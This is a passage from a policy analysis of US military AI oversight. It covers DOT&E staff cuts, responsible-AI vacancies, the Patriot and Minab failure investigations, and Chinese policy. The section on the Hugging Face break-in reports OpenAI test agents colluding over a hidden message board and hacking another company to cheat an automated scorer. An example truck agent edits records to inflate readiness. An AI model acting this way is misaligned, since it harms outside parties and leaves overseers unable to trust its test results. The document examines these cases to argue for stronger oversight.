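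Congress created DOT&E in response to malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Congress added live-fire testing in 1986, after unrealistic tests of how well the Bradley fighting vehicle would survive being hit.

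A more recent case is the armored trucks that protected troops from roadside bombs in Afghanistan. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) credits DOT&E with finding deficiencies that led to improvements in the trucks, and says this saved more than 2,000 lives. That is probably the number of lives saved by the trucks as a whole, so it overstates the testers' contribution.

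### The May 2025 order

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, with at most one member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career rank. The acting under secretary for acquisition had seven days to end all contractor support. The office could request contractors again after 60 days, subject to the deputy secretary's review, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon's weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions*.

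To justify the order, Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that these got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. He also estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. In a video about the order, he said he wanted to make sure "that warfighters get what they need faster," DefenseScoop reported.

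The department has not published the internal review, so outsiders can't check which functions it found redundant. DOT&E's results suggest that its main work was not redundant. In fiscal 2025 the office judged the testing of 26 systems and found it only partially adequate for six and inadequate for four. If the services' testing had already been good enough, DOT&E should have objected in fewer than 10 of the 26 cases. Some of its other work, such as policy writing, may have duplicated work done elsewhere.

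The savings are also hard to find, because Congress kept the office's 2026 funding close to the 2025 level.

The argument about speed is more serious. In November 2025 Hegseth told an audience at the National War College, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," according to Military Times. Accepting more acquisition risk can protect troops, as with the ship's replacement software, but the only way to know when it does is to test.

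The order came more than seven months before the January 2026 AI strategy, so that strategy can't have caused it. The department was trying to cut its whole workforce by 5 to 8 percent at the time, and it later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, had taken part in the internal review. Cost-cutting could explain a cut at DOT&E, but not one so much deeper than the 5 to 8 percent target.

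### How many people the office lost

Published accounts disagree about the size of DOT&E before the order because they count different things.

| Starting figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 94 | People on board, of whom 82 were civilians and 12 were military |
| 126 | Authorized civilian positions, filled or vacant |
| 106 | Authorized civilian positions that were filled |
| 89 | Authorized civilian positions in the units that GAO's staffing table lists |

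The figure of 94 comes from a defense official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The figures of 126 and 106 come from GAO's June 2026 review, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

Two discrepancies remain, and the possible explanations for them are unconfirmed. GAO's figure of 106 filled positions is 24 higher than the official's figure of 82 civilians. Some of the difference may be Army, Navy or Air Force civilian employees who worked at DOT&E, since Hegseth ordered such staff back to their services. GAO's table also falls 37 positions short of 126. Some of the missing positions may have been in the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the reorganization abolished and the table doesn't list.

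The cut ranges from about half to 76 percent, depending on the starting figure. The fall from 126 to 30, or 76 percent, best measures the planned cut because both numbers count authorized civilian positions. The fall from 106 to 30, or 72 percent, better reflects how many people had to leave.

GAO gives the positions by unit. The figures include administrative staff but no military personnel.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
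|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The department restored enough positions to raise the total by half from its June 2025 level, but unevenly across units. Cyber assessment regained almost all of its positions, while the land unit had only five of its original 19. The naval unit, which would follow the warship's software, had eight of 15. No unit is dedicated to AI or autonomy. The directorate with "emerging technologies" in its title is gone, and its work may have passed to the remaining staff or stopped.

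An authorized position may also be vacant. The office issued six layoff notices between June and October 2025, and a government-wide pause on layoffs began in November. There is no public count of working staff since then. The January 2026 table is the latest known count of positions.

The office lost knowledge and rank along with staff. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both, and they cited gaps in electronic warfare. After the contractors left, the staff lacked proper access to a central store of test data for about two months. The deputy directors, whose positions were abolished, had ranked roughly with two-star generals. Action officers, who supervise nobody, took over their roles in addition to their own work. An action officer who wants the Navy to repeat a sea trial in fog may now have to persuade an admiral without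 a senior civilian's support.

GAO concluded that the cuts limit how many programs DOT&E can oversee and how closely. It relied partly on interviews with the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office, but it also had the staffing data. GAO reported a higher risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify any weapon that had.

### Why the oversight list shrank

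DOT&E keeps a list of the programs whose testing it oversees. The list had 237 programs in fiscal 2021, 243 in 2022, 266 in 2023 and 265 in 2024. In 2025 it fell 35 percent, to 173.

GAO found that some of the 92 programs had finished testing, that the department had canceled or merged others, and that DOT&E had decided some no longer needed oversight. The office also combined entries to match how it was already doing the work, so part of the decline is a change in bookkeeping. The decline therefore does not show that the office abandoned 92 programs for lack of staff. GAO's public summary does not give a number for each cause, so outsiders cannot tell how many programs lost a reviewer they still needed.

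The timing still suggests that staffing played a part, because the list had been stable for years and then shrank within months of the order. Warren's office reports that the department told the senator on August 5, 2025, that the list had 251 programs, and that two days later DOT&E posted a version with nearly 100 fewer. POGO counts a fall from 251 to 152, which covers only programs whose operational testing DOT&E oversees, while the 173 also includes programs listed only for live-fire testing.

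DOT&E stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new standard rifle, according to POGO. Warren's office lists the Army's planned long-range assault aircraft among the programs removed from oversight, along with several space programs for missile warning and tracking that could become part of Golden Dome. The services can still test these programs themselves, but DOT&E no longer has to approve their test plans.

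The office's staff shrank faster than its list of programs. Dividing the fiscal 2024 list by the 126 civilian positions authorized in May 2025 gives about 2.1 programs per position. With 173 programs and 45 positions, the ratio rose to 3.8. These ratios are rough, because the positions include administrative staff and a submarine takes far more work than a radio.

DOT&E's criteria for the list are high cost, strong interest from Congress or the department, and importance to a critical combat mission. An AI update to a ship could meet the last criterion, but the truck agent probably meets none. The staff cuts at DOT&E make little difference to oversight of the truck agent, because no action officer would have followed the agent anyway.

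### What the smaller office produced

Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth appointed to lead the reorganization, wrote in the annual report that DOT&E had "maintained its objectivity and independence." The office's work in fiscal 2025 supports this. Of the 11 systems whose operational effectiveness it could judge, it found four effective (36 percent), compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. An office pressured to approve everything would be unlikely to become harsher. The share of tests it considered adequate was about the same as in earlier years. It also completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

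But the fiscal year ended on September 30, only four months after the order, so staff who later left did much of this work. The 2026 results will be a better test.

The same report also gives reasons to want more testers. In 10 of its 28 system reports, DOT&E lacked the data to fully judge at least one quality, because the evidence came from early fielding or early tests. One cause of inadequate testing was a lack of operational testing before early fielding. Quade's office wants the department to recruit and keep experts in software engineering, data analysis and AI. It also wants developers and operational testers to collect more data together, which could save months if DOT&E has enough people to check how the developers collected the data.

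### Three people for responsible AI

DOT&E deals mainly with weapons. For other AI, the department has an approach called Responsible AI, which aims to make systems safe and trustworthy. A small division within CDAO supports this work across the department, and the services and agencies carry it out.

GAO reviewed the program in October 2026. The department had authorized 10 positions for it in 2023, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an online summary of the review. That month the department had 378 reported uses of AI. The three employees don't have to inspect each one, but the services depend on them for tools, guidance and help with hard cases.

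*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. The number alone doesn't show how much safety work is missing, since an effort could be as simple as naming a responsible official or as hard as building a test tool.

The council that brings together responsible AI staff from across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. If the Air Force had found one of its agents editing maintenance records during that time, the council would have been the obvious place to warn the Army. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that working together would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI and government-wide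 resources for managing AI risk. The staff were therefore still doing some safety work, but there were too few of them to do it all. The council still has no charter setting how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

GAO also surveyed 10 services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. The Marine Corps reported that the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that suppliers did not disclose enough about their models' data or algorithms. These 10 answers can't be generalized to other projects, but they show that some of the work continues without a full central staff.

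Even with all 10 positions filled, the division would be a weaker check than DOT&E because it belongs to CDAO, which is responsible for spreading AI through the department. The division's own task is to speed up adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring, and it also works to reduce policy barriers. Until August 2025, CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary, who moved it to "drive AI adoption," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Since the move, a division head who wants to stop the truck agent has one more manager to convince.

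Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also applied the term Responsible AI to the use of models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. New hires could therefore work on contract terms instead of tests, so it helps to read the job descriptions along with the number of filled positions.

### Lapses that began before 2025

Some of these problems are older than the Trump administration's policy. In December 2023 GAO found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, which made it hard to forecast how many people it needed. The delay in defining CDAO's role goes back at least to June 2024, when two of the necessary documents were still drafts, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General.

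The council stopped meeting in late 2024, around the time of President Biden's detailed memorandum on AI, and started again under President Trump. The neglect of responsible AI therefore did not begin in January 2025. Both administrations also had time to complete the plan that included the 29 unfinished efforts. It is not publicly known when the seven vacancies arose, so they can't be attributed to either administration.

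The cuts to DOT&E, the decision to move CDAO, and the department's choice about the vacancies all clearly date from 2025. The department inherited a weak program and, as of February 2026, did not expect to add staff to it while expanding the use of AI.

### What Congress asked for and what changed

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the DOT&E order "reckless and damaging." Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth in October 2025 and again in August 2026, asking for the analysis behind the cuts and the reason for each removal from the list. In the first letter, they also cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, but they offered no direct evidence.

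In the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress required the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. The department then proposed the two-thirds cut for 2027. Appropriators had also asked for a report on how the reorganization had affected testing, due within 60 days of their 2026 act. DOT&E had not delivered it by May 2026.

GAO made no formal recommendations about DOT&E in June, but it suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of programs on the fast acquisition pathway, which action officers feared the services could use to avoid certain tests. It also questioned whether DOT&E's existing power to set its own staffing and leadership ranks was sufficient. DOT&E was analyzing its workload at the time, and its director was trying to turn the deputy roles into supervisory positions, though still at a lower rank than before.

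On responsible AI, GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both, but several of GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration were still open in May 2026. The DoD Office of Inspector General announced a check on its own AI recommendations in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026).

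By July 31, 2026, DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports, one of outsiders' main sources, from its public website, and readers now needed a Defense Department access card, according to Senator Warren's office. An official explained that adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

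The official's concern is plausible, since software can search decades of test results far faster than analysts can. But here concern about rival states' AI has directly reduced public scrutiny of American weapons. Congress can still receive the reports, but the public, independent researchers and small suppliers can't use them to learn which faults DOT&E found or whether anyone fixed them. The older reports had been public for years and foreign governments may already have copies, so removing those hinders American readers more than it protects secrets.

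## Checking what changes after an AI failure

An institution that takes AI failures seriously should change something after a bad one, such as a design, a rule, a budget or the way it checks the next system. Three cases allow a comparison. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and the investigations ended long ago. In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab during a campaign that relied on AI-supported targeting. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

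### How the military investigates an aircraft crash

Failure analysis depends on a duty to report, preserved records, an investigator independent of the program, findings others can use, and a change in design or rules. American military aviation has all of these. After a serious crash, the service normally runs two investigations. Safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality, so a mechanic can admit a mistake without fear of punishment. They then share the lessons within the military. A separate board gathers evidence for legal purposes and usually publishes its report. Federal law requires most of that board's voting members to come from outside the unit that had the accident.

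Published rules for military AI are much thinner, though internal or classified ones may go further.

| Requirement | Serious military aircraft crash | Failure of a military AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Yes | Only if the result counts as an accident under other rules |
| Preserved records | Flight recorders, wreckage and maintenance logs | AI principles call for "auditable" methods; no known common rule on what to keep |
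| Independent investigator | Required by law | No standing body; commanders can appoint someone |
| Shared finding | Safety centers circulate lessons; the legal report is usually public | No known central collection |
| Change in design or rules | Services track recommendations and can ground a fleet | Left to each program |

An AI failure that wrecks a vehicle or kills a soldier would still lead to an ordinary accident investigation, but a failure that does no immediate damage might not. If the warship's software labels a fishing boat as an attack craft and a sailor notices in time, nobody is hurt, and the evidence may disappear with the next software update. The truck agent that edits maintenance records breaks nothing. The June 2026 presidential memorandum did not make anyone responsible for analyzing such malfunctions, and the Senate's proposed repository for failures would cover only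 autonomous weapons.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's software tracks flying objects, classifies them and can fire on them automatically. On March 23, 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base and killed both crew members. On April 2 another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

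Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. The software had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, because the aircraft's flight path matched the criteria for one. Engineers had written those criteria to cover many missiles found around the world instead of limiting them to the ones Iraq might have. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder did not respond, probably because of a fault. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little information beyond their own radar. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they followed their rules for self-defense. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats and had done little to help them spot false alarms.

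A crash investigator could blame the software, the transponder, the shipping schedule, the rules or the training, and each calls for a different fix. Fixing one alone was not enough. After the Tornado's loss, commanders told crews to keep their launchers on standby, which should have given people time to check a target. *Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, describes how this safeguard failed ten days later. A false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and the battery, still set to fire automatically, launched at the F/A-18.

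The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the whole system in a 2005 report. Patriot crews defended against a handful of ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Software that made one fatal mistake per million encounters would shoot down two friendly aircraft in two million. The board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than this war. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

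The board also criticized the friend-or-foe system, known as Mode 4. It had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. The services replaced Mode 4 with a newer version but were still completing the switch in 2020. The Army also revised Patriot's software and training. John Hawley, a psychologist the Army asked to study the crews' part in the shootdowns, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that training still fell short of what such an automated weapon requires.

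The Pentagon did learn from the Patriot shootdowns, but slowly and unevenly. It had strong reasons to learn, because the shootdowns killed an American pilot and a British aircrew, and Britain could hold its own inquiry and publish the result.

### Who or what failed at Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School came on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. By March 11, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026).

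The best-supported cause is outdated intelligence. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, worked out the strike coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as part of a neighboring military base (Daily Sabah, *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*, 2026). According to further press reports, which 25 senators summarized in a July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but did so in a tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

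People also made decisions that let the error through. Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets carried repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, but there was more time than that to check each one because, as the senators pointed out, the administration had spent weeks planning the war. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly listed reduced staffing for preventing civilian harm as another cause (IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026)).

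The role of the software is much less clear. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps officers choose and manage targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, told a conference in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, though he was not reporting the inquiry's findings. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March thought the cause was probably ordinary human error. But the unreleased review reportedly named reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

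These accounts can all be true. Maven could have worked as designed and recommended the site because the database listed it as a military building, and an officer could then have approved it. A paper list with the same outdated entry might have led officers to strike the same school. To show that AI made the strike more likely, investigators would need more specific evidence, for example that Maven moved the site up the target list, that its display made the record look more recent than it was, or that officers checked its suggestions less carefully than a colleague's.

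Each explanation requires a different repair. Engineers could connect the analysts' tool to the targeting database, which would help even if the military stopped using AI. Commanders could require a new photograph of any site with an old record. Palantir could make the warning block a strike until a named officer dealt with it. If the department bought better AI but left the 2019 note out of the database, the new system would repeat the mistake.

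Suppliers may not know enough to help after a failure, since they can't correct a fault in their model if the customer doesn't tell them about it. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

### What the Pentagon has released about Minab

According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the strike. It also has not announced any changes resulting from the inquiry to its targeting databases, Maven or its rules for checking old targets.

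The investigation did meet one of the requirements, because the Pentagon gave it to a general from outside CENTCOM, though it has not named the general. Egypt Independent (2026) reported that, according to lawmakers, the general submitted a first version in April and CENTCOM has held it since. That weakens the investigator's independence, because the command that carried out the strike controls the report.

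An official told CNN, in a story that the local broadcaster KEYT carried in July, that the report was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes that needed more examination. The official also said the inquiry had replaced the last stage of the usual intelligence review because the case called for a body with no part in the strike. Both explanations are reasonable. Britain took more than a year to publish its findings on the Tornado, and the Defense Science Board's report came almost two years after the shootdowns. But the senators had asked for the complete report, an unclassified version for public release and a plan to prevent a recurrence, all by July 20. Even if the full report needed longer, the department could have said whether it had fixed the database. It was still using Maven through the summer and autumn, so any fault in the way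 officers used it could have caused another death before the final report.

Larry Lewis, who founded a center on AI and autonomy at the research organization CNA, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards." He added that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features to protect civilians. Palantir has begun offering them anyway and has publicly changed its sales pitch, but its customer has not yet publicly changed any rules. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's new emphasis on civilian protection to the political trouble it expects in a divided Washington.

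### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Minab case concerns accident risk. The July break-in is much closer to misalignment risk, because AI agents pursued an aim their developer had not given them. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills when they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how an automated scorer judged their work, so that they could trick it into passing solutions to impossible tasks (SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*).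 The army's truck agent does the same thing on a small scale when it edits records to raise its readiness figure.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened. In May, the Pentagon agreed to put models from OpenAI and other suppliers on classified networks. An army that runs agents on such a model would need its own way to detect misbehavior, since even the developer initially missed it in its own test.

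This failure analysis was better than the one after Minab in several respects. OpenAI had kept detailed records of what the agents did. It let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, work on its premises for a total of six days. The investigators were not on OpenAI's payroll, although they used about $400,000 in computing credits from the company. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their report came out within seven weeks of the attack.

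OpenAI still had a large say in what the investigators could examine. Its agreement with them limited the study to the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, and almost all their data came from July 7 to 13. Redwood Research points out that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13, but both were out of scope. An aircraft accident board would also have asked who had approved the test, who was supposed to be watching and why nobody saw the warning signs. No law required OpenAI to invite outside investigators, and it or a competitor could refuse to do so after the next failure.

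### What the White House did in August and September

The White House's response seems to begin in August. On August 3 and 4, officials met with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to go over a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). On August 5, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on confidential safety measures and on lawmakers who called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc."

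The timing is misleading because President Trump ordered the framework on June 2, more than a month before the break-in. His order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials until August 1 to design it. The meetings would probably have taken place even without the agents' escape. The break-in may have affected what people discussed, but outsiders can't check because the White House had still not published the framework in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

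Defense agencies are central to this work. The defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, shares responsibility for the framework with the Treasury and homeland security secretaries. The NSA director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." A company may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing it after industry objected. The defense secretary also had 30 days to prioritize the cyber defense of the department's own systems.

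These duties mostly concern attacks on computer systems. The NSA's classified benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities," meaning how well it could break into a network. A high score would show officials that a model could do what OpenAI's agents did, but not whether it would do so without being asked, which was the alarming part of the July break-in. To find that out, testers would have to give the model an ordinary task, leave a way out of the test environment and watch what it did. The NSA may run such tests in secret, but the order does not call for them.

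On September 29 Trump signed another order, directing agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications (Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The president's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The new name will mostly affect people who search budgets and other government records by keyword.

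The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding," but the government can't penalize a company for ignoring a moral obligation.

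| Measure | Who received a task | Deadline | Money | Role of defense agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | NSA director and several cabinet secretaries | 30 or 60 days | None attached | Central |
| August testing framework | Companies that choose to take part | Up to 30 days of early access per model | Unknown | NSA decides which models qualify |
| September 29 order | All agencies adopt the new term; science adviser drafts a definition | 60 days for the definition | None reported | Use the new term |
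| September 29 accord | Six companies | None reported | None reported | None reported |

None of these measures is known to require anyone to investigate a failure of military AI. They also leave the main civilian tester in a weak position. The Commerce Department's small center for testing AI models had no permanent leader by November and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). That could bring test results to the president's advisers sooner, but it also means the testers answer, at least informally, to people who promote the models.

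### The case for voluntary measures

Trump gave the officials' reasoning in his June order. He wrote that the United States leads in AI because the government has refused to burden the industry with regulation, and that working closely with companies will get the best and most secure technology into use quickly against any threat. Nothing in the order may be read as creating a mandatory license for new models. At the September event, the vice president also praised working with companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

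There are practical reasons to prefer a voluntary framework, beyond a dislike of regulation. Officials can start one in two months and revise it when the models change, while Congress may take years to pass a law. The companies also have most of the expertise and all of the records. They may share an embarrassing fault more readily if they expect it to stay out of the newspapers, and military safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality for the same reason. The Hugging Face investigation is good evidence for this view, because a voluntary agreement led to a detailed public account faster than the Pentagon has produced one about Minab.

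But in aviation, the services must investigate a serious crash whether or not the unit wants them to, and a public inquiry normally accompanies the confidential one. The August framework has no known equivalent of the mandatory investigation or the public inquiry. The signatories also disagree about how much it achieved. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start."

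The administration's dispute with Anthropic also showed that it was willing to compel AI companies when it wanted something badly enough. The Defense Department could use its contracts to make every supplier report serious misbehavior by its models and preserve the records. The department would not need a new law or a licensing system, and the rule would bind only companies that chose to sell to the military.

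### Whether the ranking changed

The failures of 2026 have changed how officials talk. In September the president hosted a signing ceremony for a safety accord, eight months after the defense secretary listed testing among the "blockers." But the measures that gave named officials deadlines for AI security and assurance date from June, before the break-in, and do not refer to Minab. The measures that followed the break-in gave defense agencies no known funding or new duties to prevent or investigate failures.

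The Pentagon did set dates for its work on fielding. Hegseth's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command became public on September 30, the day after the accord. An internal memo of November 30 sets a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating, DefenseScoop reported. The command could improve safety by putting one commander in charge of standards for drones. Still, the Pentagon had a target date for it within nine weeks, while nine months after Minab it had not published a plan for preventing a repeat.

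The evidence up to early December therefore suggests that officials have changed their language more than their ranking of the risks. It is weaker evidence about classified work, where the NSA may already be testing for the behavior that OpenAI missed. It also can't yet cover the budget, because the first request that officials could have shaped after both failures is the one for fiscal 2028, normally due in early 2027.

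## Comparing the United States with China, Britain and NATO

American evidence alone can't show whether rivalry with China explains the Pentagon's ranking, because it includes no case of the United States without that rivalry. Other militaries are the nearest substitute. If states that feel the same rivalry treat accident risk differently, rivalry alone does not determine the ranking, and laws or the strength of independent testers may matter as much. If they all treat it alike, the cause could be either rivalry or the technology, since they buy similar systems and run into similar engineering problems.

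The rivalry feels similar in the United States and China. Sam Bresnick's 2024 report for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, covers 59 articles that Chinese officers, defense engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while many American experts feared that China had overtaken them. Britain and most other NATO members are less comparable because they worry more about Russia than about China.

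The main limit on this comparison is that some governments publish more than others. The Pentagon lists hundreds of research budget lines in its R-1 document, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reports on the Pentagon's staff vacancies and weapons testing. China publishes its total military spending but has no public equivalent of the R-1 or of the audits of weapons testing. A reader who only counted known failures would therefore rank the United States as the most careless because it discloses the most.

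### What the Chinese party says

Chinese leaders say that speed and safety go together. On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's commentary on the speech, *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), adds that without reins the horse could escape human control. Xi's comparison does not rank speed against safety, because it leaves open what a developer should do when safety requires slowing down.

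*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, has published both halves of this message. In May it published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), an essay on the AI frontier and the competition around it. Yu, who heads a government-backed technology institute, treats faster AI development as a strategic question for the country.

In the November 16 issue, 青原 (2026) expresses much more worry. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint. During an "intelligence explosion," 青原 writes, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. This describes misalignment risk more bluntly than any of the American strategies do. The essay also warns of accidents in war, because automated command systems leave less time for decisions and an algorithm's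 misjudgment could quickly escalate a conflict. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated both warnings on the journal's website on November 27.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It also cautions that some readers may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, so the author may not have meant runaway self-improvement.

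The essay also does badly on the questions about owners, deadlines and money, because it assigns no work to any office. It recommends building safety technology, agreeing on red lines and keeping AI under human control. It tells governments to start cooperating on low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings and public health. That leaves military AI until late, although the essay has just described how military AI could start a crisis. The essay attributes this order to distrust, which it says has made cooperation on military AI harder. It blames "individual countries" for causing that distrust by treating AI as a security matter everywhere and imposing export controls.

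Beijing also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Yet in February, China Daily published an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline "Better slow than sorry" (*Superintelligence development*, 2026). The state press evidently allows some argument about how fast to develop AI, so one essay or interview is poor evidence of what the leadership has decided.

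### What Chinese civilian rules require

Civilian ministries have come closer to setting specific duties. On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised faster work on AI legislation, with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes," controlled settings for experimenting under looser rules. Agencies would review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones.

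A legal duty to disclose incidents would go beyond the White House's August framework, which companies join voluntarily. But Wang was describing plans, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the next day that China still had no single national AI law. Reports of the announcement give no date for such a law and no budget for enforcing it.

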